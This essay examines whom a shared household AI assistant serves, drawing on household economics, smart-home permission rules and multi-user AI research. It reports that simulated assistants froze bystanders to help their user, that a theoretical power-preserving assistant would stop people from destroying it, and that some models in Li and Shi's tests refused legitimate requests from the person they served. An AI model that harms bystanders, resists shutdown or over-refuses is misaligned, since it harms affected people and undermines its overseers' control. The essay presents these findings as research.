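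The differences between the objectives in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of objective mattered much more when the assistant could move any box. Greater capability did not always make things worse for the bystander. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had to stand beside a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant then had more ways to help the user and was less likely to harm the bystander by accident. It also no longer took up a square.

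These rates depend on the comparison with an assistant that moves boxes at random. If that assistant can freeze the bystander, it presumably sometimes does, which leaves the bystander with less control to lose. This may partly explain why the lowest rate, 27%, comes from the condition with freezing. Paul would more naturally compare life with the assistant to life without one, and that comparison could give different rates.

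The definition also counts any loss, however small. If a trained assistant were as likely to help the bystander as to harm them, it would still do worse for the bystander than the random assistant in about half the layouts. Rates of 49% or 56% are therefore weak evidence that helping the user systematically harms the bystander. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, at least for an assistant that can stop people from moving.

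### How the bystander lost control

Under goal inference, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, who was trying to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. An assistant serving Ines could lock Paul out of the thermostat for the same reason.

An assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone. It estimated the user's control by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random, so its estimate already allowed for the bystander getting in the way. It was less harmful only because the researchers calculated empowerment this way. Freezing might have been more useful to an assistant that predicted the bystander's movements better.

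The bystander could also lose control when the assistant failed to act. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant learned to leave the box in place. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it. Goal inference made the loss worse because it gave the assistant no reason to consider the corner, whereas empowerment maximisation gave some value to the user being able to go there.

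But empowerment maximisation was not always better for the bystander. In one layout where the assistant could only push boxes, an assistant maximising empowerment moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. An assistant trained to infer the user's goal did not do this.

Yang and colleagues also proved a general condition for disempowerment. It concerns actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least δ bits, including later effects. If the trained assistant takes such actions η more times than the random one, the bystander loses at least ηδ bits. The bystander must therefore be worse off overall if

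ηδ > ε

where ε is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. For example, ten additional actions that each cost the bystander 0.2 bits add up to a loss of 2 bits, so gains of less than 2 bits elsewhere would not make up for it. This is close to simple accounting, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another.

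The experiments can show only so much about families because the simulated people followed fixed rules and never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. Paul could complain, unplug the assistant or buy a fan heater. The researchers also measured only how much control a person had over where they would be standing three moves later. The experiments did not involve language models, which other researchers have begun to test with several users.

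There is some evidence of similar effects outside simulations. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, describes families in which parents could see their children's prompts and chat histories. Some parents inspected the histories or required their children to ask permission, which left the children with less control over their use of the assistant.

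### Adding up two people's control

Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a far higher rate than in the main experiment, so the layouts seem to have put the two people in unusually direct conflict.

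In 52% of those 106 layouts, the bystander had more empowerment with the summed objective than with the user-only objective. The other 48% showed no significant difference. Across all 106, the bystander collected more reward, but the user collected less. In one layout that the researchers examined in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

The sum gives both people equal weight. A more general version would be

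user's empowerment + λ × bystander's empowerment

where λ = 0 gives the user-only objective and λ = 1 gives the sum. The number λ plays a similar role to a Pareto weight in the collective model, except that it applies to people's control instead of their well-being, and a designer has to choose it. Yang and colleagues say there is no "ground truth" about whom to prioritise. They also point out that the assistant would have to know what each bystander is able to do, which may be unrealistic when there are many.

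A sum also takes no account of how control is divided. Two people with 2 bits each have the same total as one person with 4 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by combining two people's power as

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂))

where I₁ and I₂ are their measure of each person's power, in bits, and ξ determines how strongly the objective favours the less powerful person. If ξ is 1, the equal division gives a P of 1, while the unequal one gives about −0.09. If both people start with 1 bit, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking the other's away completely. Heitzig and Potham describe this degree of inequality aversion as perhaps extreme but defend it as a way of protecting minimal individual rights.

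### Control that serves no goal

Heitzig and Potham do not use empowerment to measure individual power, because it takes no account of whether people can achieve anything they might want. Their alternative starts with a list of possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they tried, with a discount for delay. The formula is

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

where C₁, C₂ and so on are these discounted probabilities, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable success. If Paul could be sure of getting any of four temperatures at once, he would have 2 bits, as before. If each worked only half the time and ζ were 2, he would have none.

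*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that empowerment can fail badly as an objective. A version of its example set in Ines and Paul's house might involve seven coloured lamps that nobody cares about. At each of three moments, Paul can switch one lamp or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.

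Alternatively, the assistant could lock the lamps and let him set the heating once, to one of four temperatures at any of the three moments, or leave it unchanged. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised his empowerment would give him the lamps and lock the heating, even though he only wanted to change the temperature.

Mutual information can also be high when someone always gets the wrong result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. With one, the person achieves their goal 90% of the time. The other swaps the results, so the person never achieves it. An observer could learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from either interface.

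Empowerment is a better guide in less contrived settings. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so nobody could have control over something useless. Within an environment, empowerment and a score based on goal attainment ranked two situations the same way roughly four times out of five.

A measure based on goals would also change how an assistant behaves. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and a delay does little harm, their assistant should ask for confirmation once. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would also limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes when they have too many.

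Some of the assistant's predicted behaviour is not reassuring. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. Their work is theoretical, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

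Measuring power through goals also gives up part of what made empowerment attractive. The assistant still does not need to know what Paul wants tonight, but someone has to decide which goals to list and predict how he would pursue them. If the designer listed every temperature but left out changing the heating without Ines finding out, an assistant could take that ability away without reducing his measured power.

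## 2019 to 2026: home assistants and language models with several users

Paul may already be able to change the heating without Ines finding out, depending on which company made the couple's devices and who set them up. Amazon, Google and Apple all let several people share one home system, but each divides control differently. Many of their help pages are undated, so details given here without a date describe the products as of late 2026.

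### One account for the household

An Alexa device belongs to a single Amazon account. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, last updated on May 14, 2026, the account holder accepts the agreement for everyone who uses Alexa under the account. Amazon's device terms of October 2024 extend this acceptance to "all members of your household". Ines could therefore agree on behalf of Paul and Lotte without asking them. The contract simplifies the household in the same way as the unitary model, with one person speaking for everyone and nobody checking whether the others agree.

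Alexa can tell family members apart if each has a profile with a voice ID, which is a model of their voice. Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* explains that this does not work across accounts, even within the same Amazon Family. If Paul wants Ines's devices to recognise him, he needs a profile on her account.

Without voice profiles, Alexa responds to everyone as if they were the account holder, according to an older GearBrain guide. This isn't always bad for Paul, because an assistant that mistakes him for Ines has no reason to overrule him. But it also can't learn that he likes 21°C and she likes 18°C, so it could only treat their requests as one person's changing tastes.

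Amazon's *How Do Household Accounts Work on Alexa Devices?* describes an older arrangement in which linked adults could say "Switch account" to reach their own content. Alexa+ does not support switching. Amazon recommends that every adult upgrade their own account, or that the family register all its devices under one "primary" account. To save work, it suggests choosing the account that already has the most devices and routines, but this also gives lasting control to whoever set up the first devices.

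That control includes access to the history. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that users can review recordings and transcripts through the account. If Paul asked for 21°C while Ines was out, she could later play back his request. She could tell Amazon not to save recordings, but Amazon would then delete the voice IDs on the account and Alexa would stop recognising him. Amazon would still keep the transcripts for 30 days.

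Sharing an account exposes its holder too. In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*, a parent warns that anyone in the room can ask Alexa+ for the order history. Alexa also allows voice purchases by default, using the account's payment settings, though the account holder can require a spoken code or turn them off. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* for the United Kingdom says that anyone with access to a device can have Alexa delete the account's recordings if deletion by voice is on. Paul could therefore erase the history even though he doesn't have the password needed to read it.

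### Admins, Members and Residents

Google lets people join a shared "home" with their own accounts. Before it introduced different levels of access, everyone who joined could add or remove devices and delete the home, as PhoneArena explains. On December 16, 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google was making two levels available in its preview programme. Admins have full control. Members can use devices, but an Admin decides whether they can also change settings or see the home's activity.

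Google recommends Admin access for trusted partners and others who help manage the home. Admins can see camera recordings and a history of when people were at home, and they can remove anyone else, including the person who invited them.

Suppose Ines keeps Admin access to herself and makes Paul a Member. He can check who the Admins are and turn up the thermostat, but he needs permission to change settings to edit an automation that returns it to 18°C. He also needs access to activity to see the home's history, while Ines can see when he came and went. Google can keep the thermostat's history for up to two years.

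Lotte could also join. Google makes children under 13 Members and turns off both additional permissions by default, so she could not check who had opened the front door. According to Android Authority, these children can still control lights, play music and unlock doors.

If Ines made Paul an Admin, he would have the same permissions as her, but she might still have a stronger position in a dispute. When someone leaves a Google home, the others lose access to the thermostats, locks and cameras that person set up. Ines installed the thermostat, so by leaving she could take away Paul's control of it through the app, though he could presumably still turn the dial on the wall. In a bargaining model, this would worsen his threat point even if she never left.

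In Apple's *Share control of your home*, Residents can control every accessory at any time, while Guests can use only certain locks and other security devices, on a schedule and only when they are at the home. According to an earlier version of the instructions, the owner could allow others to add and remove people, but not to add a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker.

A HomePod can recognise up to six people, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Anyone else can still ask for music, which plays from the primary user's account. People it recognises can also have it read their messages or check their calendars. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, they then receive a notification on their own phone or tablet, so they could notice if the speaker mistook someone else for them and read out their messages. On November 13, 2026,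 Apple released HomeView, a home display with its new Siri AI, as MacRumors reported.

### The person who installs the devices

In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) used interviews and repeated short surveys to study how 18 people in homes with several users shared smart home devices. They found that the person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Participants voiced few privacy concerns about the people they lived with, but Geeng and Roesner acknowledged that this might be because most participants had brought the devices into the home themselves. Similarly, a family member who alone can read an assistant's history may have no complaints about that arrangement.

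The same features can help one partner monitor or restrict the other. Amazon's Drop In, for example, lets someone with permission start a voice or video chat through an Echo device without anyone having to answer. If Ines gives herself permission to use it, Amazon also gives permission to everyone else in her household. She and Paul could then listen in on each other, which is more equal than if only she could but leaves both with less privacy.

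*Securely control your Home accessories*, part of Apple's guide to personal safety, explains how to remove someone from a shared home and how to leave one. These steps help most when the person at risk controls the system or has moved out. In a Google home, a Member can't remove an Admin. If Paul left the home in the app but still lived in the house, Ines could still use the cameras, and he would lose whatever access he had to them.

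These rules show what a controlling partner could do, but not how often partners do it. They also don't show that equal access would prevent abuse, because a partner who can demand a password can get around most permissions. Many of the Ugandan women with mobile-money accounts had partners who knew the PIN. Giving Paul his own profile would protect him only if Ines respected it.

### One user and one reward

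Even if a smart speaker identifies everyone correctly, its language model may not have a separate role for each person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied bystanders, trace this to how developers format conversations and train models in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. A standard chat format has one role for the developer's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. If Ines and Paul both speak, the software usually has to put their words into the single user role and include their names in the text.

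Training reinforces the assumption. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, r, and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the formula fits their choices best when r_A is about 0.85 higher than r_B. If the raters divide equally, the best fit gives both answers the same reward, even though every rater preferred one of them. A single reward, like a unitary household's utility function, doesn't show who wanted what.

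A model can still serve several people. The reward depends on the request as well as the answer, so a model can learn to respond to names and roles in the text. But developers have to teach it to do so, and the usual format does not require the model to keep each person's wishes separate.

Research on AI agents often makes the same assumption. Li and Shi (2026) observe in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that most of it involves only one human, the person the agent serves. They tested 13 models in conversations with a second person, such as a buyer trying to learn the lowest price a seller would accept. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests from the person they were supposed to serve.

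But even this test has only one principal. If Ines were the principal and Paul the other person in the conversation, a loyal assistant would hold to her position when he pushed back. That is useful when selling a car, but in a marriage it would mean that an assistant the couple shares negotiates for Ines against Paul.

### Twenty-six models at the office

Yang, Zhu and colleagues designed their own test for assistants with several principals. They describe the assistant's problem as choosing an action a to

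maximise w₁U₁(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ is the utility of user i and wᵢ is that user's priority. The action must also respect rules about authority and private information. This has the same form as the collective model, with the priorities in place of Pareto weights. The difference is that economists try to infer the weights from a family's behaviour, while the researchers set them in advance.

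They tested 26 models on three kinds of task with simulated users. In the first, several colleagues made requests that could conflict, and the model had to follow whoever had more authority. For instance, a chief executive might order the model to stop a project that an engineer wanted to continue. In the second, the model had to share confidential information, such as salaries, only with authorised people, while some unauthorised users lied about their permissions. In the third, it had to find a meeting time when everyone required could attend.

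The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models and the weakest one.

| Model | Choosing which requests to follow | Carrying them out | Keeping information private | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
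| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The score for choosing requests falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. If a model should accept three requests but accepts four, and only two of those are correct, it scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or about 57 out of 100.

The best models were good at deciding whose request to follow once they knew who had authority, but they were somewhat less reliable at carrying requests out when the users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

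It was harder for models to protect information and still be helpful. A home assistant with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would almost never tell Lotte what her birthday present was, but it might often refuse to tell Paul about a parcel he had ordered himself. Some models also protected information less well as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, which matters if a persistent child can question the assistant every day.

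The best evidence that having several users is itself a problem comes from the scheduling task. Four models repeated it with everyone's constraints unchanged, but with one organiser speaking for all the participants. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Part of the gain may have come from the organiser giving clearer answers than the simulated participants, since replacing the program that played the users also changed success rates considerably. Even so, the size and consistency of the gain suggest that models have trouble keeping track of separate people.

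Other users' presence affected confidentiality too, but not always for the worse. All four models served authorised users better when nobody else took part in the conversation. But three of the four, including GPT-5.2, leaked more when the only user was someone trying to get the information. Perhaps legitimate requests from other users made the models more likely to follow the rules.

The test does not show whose wishes should count in a family. Its users are office workers, such as interns and managers, whose rank determines their authority, but Ines and Paul have no ranks. If a designer placed Ines above Paul, the assistant would choose 18°C however much he minded the cold. If the designer instead gave her a weight of 0.6 and him 0.4, and each person's satisfaction fell with the square of the distance from their favourite temperature, the assistant would choose 19.2°C. A model could follow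 either rule perfectly, so a high score on the test would not mean that the rule was a good one.

The researchers call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think authority in practice should come from explicit policies based on principles such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions. These principles can conflict at home. If Ines bought the thermostat, ownership would favour her, but consent would require asking Paul.

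In another experiment, the researchers gave the most authority to people with junior job titles and told four models that titles did not determine authority. Three did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to seniority. A model used in a home might similarly rely on assumptions about mothers, fathers or grandparents, though the experiment did not test that.

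### Different meanings of "comfortable"

In *PEC-Home*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that arises even when nobody is arguing. People who talk to each other regularly start to leave things out. Someone might first ask the assistant to turn on the bedroom air conditioner at 10 p.m. and cool the room to 26°C, and a few weeks later just ask it to make the bedroom comfortable. If Ines and Paul mean different temperatures by "comfortable", the assistant has to know who is speaking and what that person asked for before.

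With help from GPT-4o, the researchers simulated households of three and wrote each command at four levels of detail. They then tested ten older language models. With access to past conversations, GPT-4o correctly carried out 93% of complete commands, 76% of those that left out the action and the setting, and 56% of those that named only the device. Without past conversations, it got about 1% of the vaguest commands right.

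GPT-4o did slightly worse on another set of commands, in which each person's own preferences changed with conditions in the home. It got 51% of the vaguest of these commands right. An assistant for someone living alone would face this problem too, so different preferences within a household were only part of the difficulty.

Shan and colleagues' test also treats what the speaker meant as the right answer to every command. If Paul asks for a comfortable living room, the assistant should choose 21°C. That makes sense when he is alone, but it doesn't show what the assistant should do when Ines is sitting next to him. A model that always obeyed the most recent speaker could get a perfect score.

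### Conflicts in alphabetical order

Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, built a system to resolve conflicts among users. Two of its language-model agents collect everyone's schedules and preferences, and a third makes a plan, explains it and revises it after feedback. The researchers tried the system in three invented settings, each with 60 rules and 12 conflicts among three people. It found more of the relevant preferences and resolved more of the conflicts than a single GPT-4-based agent, which often missed conflicts because it had overlooked the preferences behind them.

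Each setting needed a way to decide who would get what they wanted. In an office, client consultations had priority over team meetings. In a care home, a robot served residents in alphabetical order by first name. Three housemates who disagreed about the temperature were to discuss it among themselves.

The order for the office reflects the firm's priorities. The alphabetical rule seems to exist only because the robot needed some way to choose. It is easy to understand and looks impartial, but it always favours the same people. In Ines and Paul's house, Ines would win every disagreement about the heating, and seven-year-old Lotte would overrule her father.

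Letting the housemates decide through discussion avoids this, but the heating still needs a setting in the meantime. The system's instructions stated that the housemates had agreed on 70 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) as the normal setting. If the heating stayed there until they reached a new agreement, anyone who liked 70 degrees would have little reason to reach one quickly.

Twelve people tried the system, and ten thought that finding and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, partly because they found it tiring themselves. The participants were planning for invented users, so none of them had to live with the result. Some noticed that the system made mistakes or resolved similar conflicts inconsistently. One complained that it sometimes favoured the participant and sometimes the roommate, which made it hard to plan around. A fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, would have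 been predictable, but it would always have favoured the same person.

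## Choosing whom a family assistant serves

An alphabetical rule at least makes it obvious whose wishes come first. Most designs settle this less openly, when someone decides whom the assistant works for. Research on households bears on that decision through an argument in four steps:

1. An assistant that pursues one fixed household objective treats the family as the unitary model does.
2. A household's choices can depend on which member controls its resources.
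3. An assistant changes which member controls accounts, information and devices.
4. An assistant can therefore act as a distribution factor and shift influence from one member to another.

The economists were studying money, not software, and some of these steps have much better support than others.

### How far the evidence goes

Giving an assistant a single fixed objective amounts to the unitary assumption almost by definition, at least for the decisions the assistant makes. An assistant that gave Ana and Ben separate weights but never changed them would also be maximising one household utility function, as a couple with fixed Pareto weights does.

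There is good evidence that control over resources can change what a household does, although the recent trials suggest that it often doesn't. Two other experiments that Jayachandran and Voena describe are closer to the case of an assistant, because they mainly changed who controlled property. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a researcher told a randomly chosen group about a little-known rule that gives married women an equal share in their husbands' property. Spending on the women's own consumption rose, and their husbands drank less. In Uganda, researchers used persuasion and small payments to get couples to register some of their sugarcane plots in the wife's name, with the revenue going to her bank account. The wives then took more part in household decisions generally. The name on an account can evidently matter, but these accounts received a family's income, unlike a thermostat's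 account.

The claim that assistants change who controls things is partly an interpretation of companies' permission rules, but fieldwork also supports it. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 parents and 23 children in 21 Taiwanese families about their home energy use. Fathers more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it when it didn't suit someone. Ten fathers had put the air conditioning in a child's bedroom on an automatic schedule. In one family, the daughter fell asleep at a different time every night, so her mother had to start the timer by hand. When the mother forgot, her husband messaged her the next morning.

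The conclusion that an assistant can act as a distribution factor rests on an analogy. Jayachandran and Voena give the example of a law requiring women to get their husbands' consent for certain decisions, and a setting that requires Ana to get Ben's approval for her purchases looks similar. But a distribution factor must not change the family's budget, and an assistant that finds cheaper gas does change it. If the family spent more on Ana after installing the assistant, the reason could be the savings rather than a change in her bargaining power.

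The effect could also be too small to matter. In models of limited commitment, a slightly better alternative to the marriage changes nothing, and few people would reconsider a marriage because of who controls the thermostat. The analogy is stronger in the separate spheres model, where the threat point depends on what each spouse can do when cooperation breaks down. If Ben can run the heating, the shopping and the bills without Ana, but she needs him for all three, he has less to lose from a long argument. This matters more as families hand over more tasks to an assistant. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) describes domestic AI changing from an assistant that people call on into one that is always present.

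Some evidence suggests that account arrangements affect influence. The economist Ronza found that the link between a partner's income and authority over decisions was weaker in couples with joint or mixed accounts. But couples choose their own accounts, so those who already decide things together may be more likely to open a joint one.

Unlike money, an assistant can be fully available to both spouses, so giving Ana control over the shopping need not take any away from Ben unless they want different things.

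A direct test would randomly choose which adult's name goes on the account, then measure each adult's say in decisions and what the family buys. Without such a trial, the conclusion remains a plausible hypothesis, but designers still have reason to consider what they should do if it is true.

### Two plans for Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana alone chooses between two heating settings, and Ben alone chooses between two ways of doing the week's shopping. There are four possible outcomes, so the household has 2 bits of empowerment, and Ana and Ben have 1 bit each.

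The designer is considering two upgrades. Plan P runs everything through Ben's account and lets him choose among eight combinations of heating and shopping. Plan Q lets Ana keep her choice of two heating settings and gives Ben three shopping options, for six possible combinations.

| | Household | Ana | Ben | Sum of Ana's and Ben's bits | Lower of the two | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
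| Now | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Plan P | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| Plan Q | 2.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.00 | 2.26 |

An assistant would choose plan P whether it maximised the household's total, served only Ben, or added up the two members' scores. When people's options combine freely, the household's score, log₂(2 × 3), equals the sum of the members' scores, log₂ 2 + log₂ 3. In that case, a designer could replace "the household" with "each member, counted equally" without changing the assistant's choices.

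Weights would help only if they favoured Ana enough for plan Q to score higher than plan P. If her bits have weight w and Ben's have weight 1 − w, plan P scores 3(1 − w) and plan Q scores w + 1.58(1 − w), so w must be above about 0.59.

Plan Q is better than plan P under three other rules. If the assistant maximises the lower score, Q is better because Ana has 1 bit instead of none. If it adds the square roots of the scores, Q is better because a person's first bit then counts for more than their third. A rule that forbids any member's loss excludes P, since Ana would lose the bit she has now.

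These rules have drawbacks. Plan Q gives up two of the eight outcomes, and if Ana and Ben agreed about everything, she might well prefer to have all eight available and let him press the buttons. The rule against losses also preserves whatever division the family starts with. If the family already lived under plan P, Ben would lose 1.42 bits by moving to plan Q, so the same rule would forbid the move and leave Ana with nothing.

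The numbers were chosen to make a difficult case. Most of an assistant's tasks, such as getting the boiler repaired, would pass under every rule in the table.

### Serving the account holder

If an assistant serves whoever holds the account, it is always clear whom it should obey. The account holder accepted the terms and often pays the bills, and someone has to be able to cancel a former lodger's access or a child's excessive toy order. The assistant needs little information beyond who the account holder is and what that person wants. This is probably the best design for someone who lives alone.

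A family assistant that serves only the person who set it up leaves everyone else without a say. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research that distinguished "pilot" users, who install a system and choose its settings, from "passenger" users, who have to live with them. One of the Taiwanese fathers in their study, an engineer they call Brandon, capped the water heater at 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water and then mix it with cold. His wife, Ashley, found this too cold and raised it to 50°C in winter. He would turn it back down, and sometimes she discovered this after she had undressed. Eventually she gave in and got used to changing the temperature herself before each shower.

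A loyal assistant would have done Brandon's part of this for him, and sooner. Yang and colleagues report that in their simulations with a bystander, the assistant took actions that helped the user at the bystander's expense even when reversible or mutually beneficial ones were available. An assistant could therefore do less harm, with little loss to its user, by preferring options that leave other people's controls alone. That would not save Ana's heating, though, because an assistant loyal to Ben would have to give up nearly half the score he gets under plan P to choose plan Q.

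### Serving the household as one

Treating the household as a single user has more merit than economists' criticism of the unitary model might suggest. One advantage is privacy. The assistant needs no voice profiles and no record of who asked for what, so neither spouse can use such a record against the other.

It also leaves families to make their own arrangements. When the researchers in Taiwan asked one mother how her family discussed energy use, she laughed and said they would never hold a meeting about it. An assistant that asked everyone to state and rank their preferences would impose a procedure that few families have chosen.

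Families do share many aims. Every family in the Taiwanese study talked about not wasting energy, and 12 parents considered running a dehumidifier necessary, because damp houses in that climate go mouldy, which affects everyone living in them. An assistant can pursue aims like these without telling family members apart. Finally, if paying the mother rather than the father often makes no detectable difference to children, whose name is on the assistant's account may not make much difference either.

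One agent can also serve people who differ, as long as it doesn't assume that they all want the same thing. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), testers of a shared home assistant called AgoraNest were very satisfied with how it handled conflicts and said that it improved their families' peace of mind. They were testing it for its developers, so this is only weak evidence. A single household setting could not have satisfied everyone in the design workshops. One adult wanted a slider for how much of the day the AI could plan before asking, while an older participant wanted only to choose reminders.

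The main weakness of this design is the source of its single objective, which has to be either past behaviour or someone's description of the family. Past behaviour can look consistent because everyone agrees or because one member decides. In Brandon and Ashley's house, the heater's log would probably show a normal setting of 42°C with brief departures in winter, and an assistant might learn to correct them. A description is no safer if it comes from the person who set up the system.

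The null results are also less reassuring than they look, because some of the wives may never have controlled the money, and the trials mostly measured purchases and children's outcomes, which can stay the same when a member loses control. Under plan P, Ben might set the heating exactly as Ana likes, but she would have no say in it. Jayachandran and Voena argue that most people would not be satisfied with that.

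This criticism weakens the privacy argument less, since some protections don't require the assistant to identify anyone. In another of the Taiwanese families, a visiting grandmother who spoke no English and disliked the automated controls turned the air conditioning on and off with a wall switch. She didn't need a profile or a password to do this, but it sometimes stopped the schedule from working, and the family noticed only when the room got hot.

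Hong and colleagues suggest limiting the single objective rather than abandoning it. They distinguish collective goods, such as thrift, from "plural and contestable" ones, such as comfort. A home system should support the collective goods and keep any arrangements about the contestable ones visible and easy to change. By this standard, the dehumidifier could follow a household rule, but the water heater shouldn't. Someone still has to decide which goods are contestable, and family members may disagree about that, since Brandon thought of his 42°C setting as thrift.

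### Serving each member, with weights

An assistant modelled on the collective approach would keep each member's wishes separate and maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. This has the advantage of keeping disagreements visible. If Ines wants 18°C and Paul wants 21°C, the assistant would treat 19.5°C as a compromise rather than a shared preference.

This design needs more information than either of the others. The assistant has to recognise who is speaking, learn what each person wants and compare how strongly they want it. Comparing strength is hard because equal weights, like Pareto weights, mean little unless both people's utilities are on the same scale.

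Every common scale for comparing people's payoffs favours someone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes in one of its models that each person's payoffs across all the options add up to 1. This makes people comparable, but it favours those who care about fewer things. A man who cares only about the heating can put the full 1 on it, while a woman who cares equally about four things can put only 0.25 on each.

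### When members exaggerate

When an assistant weighs several people's wishes, each person has a reason to misstate their own. In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot acts for several people but starts without information about their payoffs. It learns about the payoffs, usually by observing what people do, and then tries to maximise a combination of them, such as the sum or the lowest payoff. Each person may gain by misleading the robot into doing what suits them.

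Suppose the family's assistant sets the heating to the average of the temperatures Ines and Paul ask for. Ines wants 18°C, Paul wants 21°C, and each cares only about their own comfort. If both answer honestly, the assistant sets the heating to 19.5°C. If Paul asks for 24°C instead, the average becomes 21°C, which is what he wants. Ines then has a reason to ask for less than 18°C.

If the system accepts requests from 16°C to 26°C, their requests end up at opposite ends of the range and the heating settles at 21°C. If it accepts 13°C to 23°C, the heating settles at 18°C. The winner depends on the range an engineer happened to allow, and the assistant has learned almost nothing about either of them.

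A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 shows how hard it is to avoid rewarding strategic behavior. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to robots that learn from several people. If people can have any preferences, and what they do while the robot is learning matters little to them in itself, every deterministic method sometimes rewards such behavior unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

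Temperature is an easier case because each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it. The assistant could take the middle of three numbers: Ines's request, Paul's request and a fixed default of 19°C. With honest requests the result is 19°C. Paul can't raise it by asking for 24°C, and Ines can't lower it by asking for 15°C, so neither gains by exaggerating. But the default sets the temperature whenever it lies between their requests, and many household decisions, such as where to go on holiday, don't have this structure.

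The researchers also tested whether deception could benefit the deceiver in a small simulated world with two people. Honesty was the best strategy when the other person wanted something the would-be deceiver also valued, but a misleading demonstration did better when the other person wanted something the deceiver had no use for. A follow-up paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that a computer can work out such a demonstration quickly, so computational difficulty does not protect against this kind of deception.

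As a remedy, the follow-up proposes learning from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. In a vote among three people over three options, strategic voting benefited the voter for a third of possible preferences when the vote had no direct consequences for them, but for only a ninth when those consequences mattered as much as the robot's later action.

The assistant could let Paul control the heating for a trial period, then set it to the average of the temperature he chose and Ines's 18°C. Suppose his discomfort rises with the square of the distance from 21°C, and he cares equally about the trial and the period after it. His best choice is then 21.6°C instead of 24°C, because he has to live with his choice during the trial. The final setting is 19.8°C, close to the 19.5°C that an honest choice would give.

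The remedy is less convenient for a family than for a team with separate tasks. Heating is a shared good, so Ines also has to live with Paul's demonstration, though she likes warm rooms less than he does. The theory also assumes that people distort their wishes to get more of what they want, but someone who fears a partner's reaction may understate their wishes. If Ashley told an assistant that 42°C was fine, to keep the peace, a penalty for exaggeration would not help the assistant learn that she wanted 50°C.

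### Where the weights come from

A designer could estimate weights from how couples behave. In the experiment with Chinese couples, the weights were about 0.6 for husbands and 0.4 for wives. *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption* (2026) cites a study of Australian survey data by Gu and co-authors that estimated the same split from couples' investments. With these weights, Ines and Paul's heating would be set to 19.8°C instead of 19.5°C. Ines would hardly notice the difference on one evening, but the weights would favor Paul in every disagreement, including those over money.

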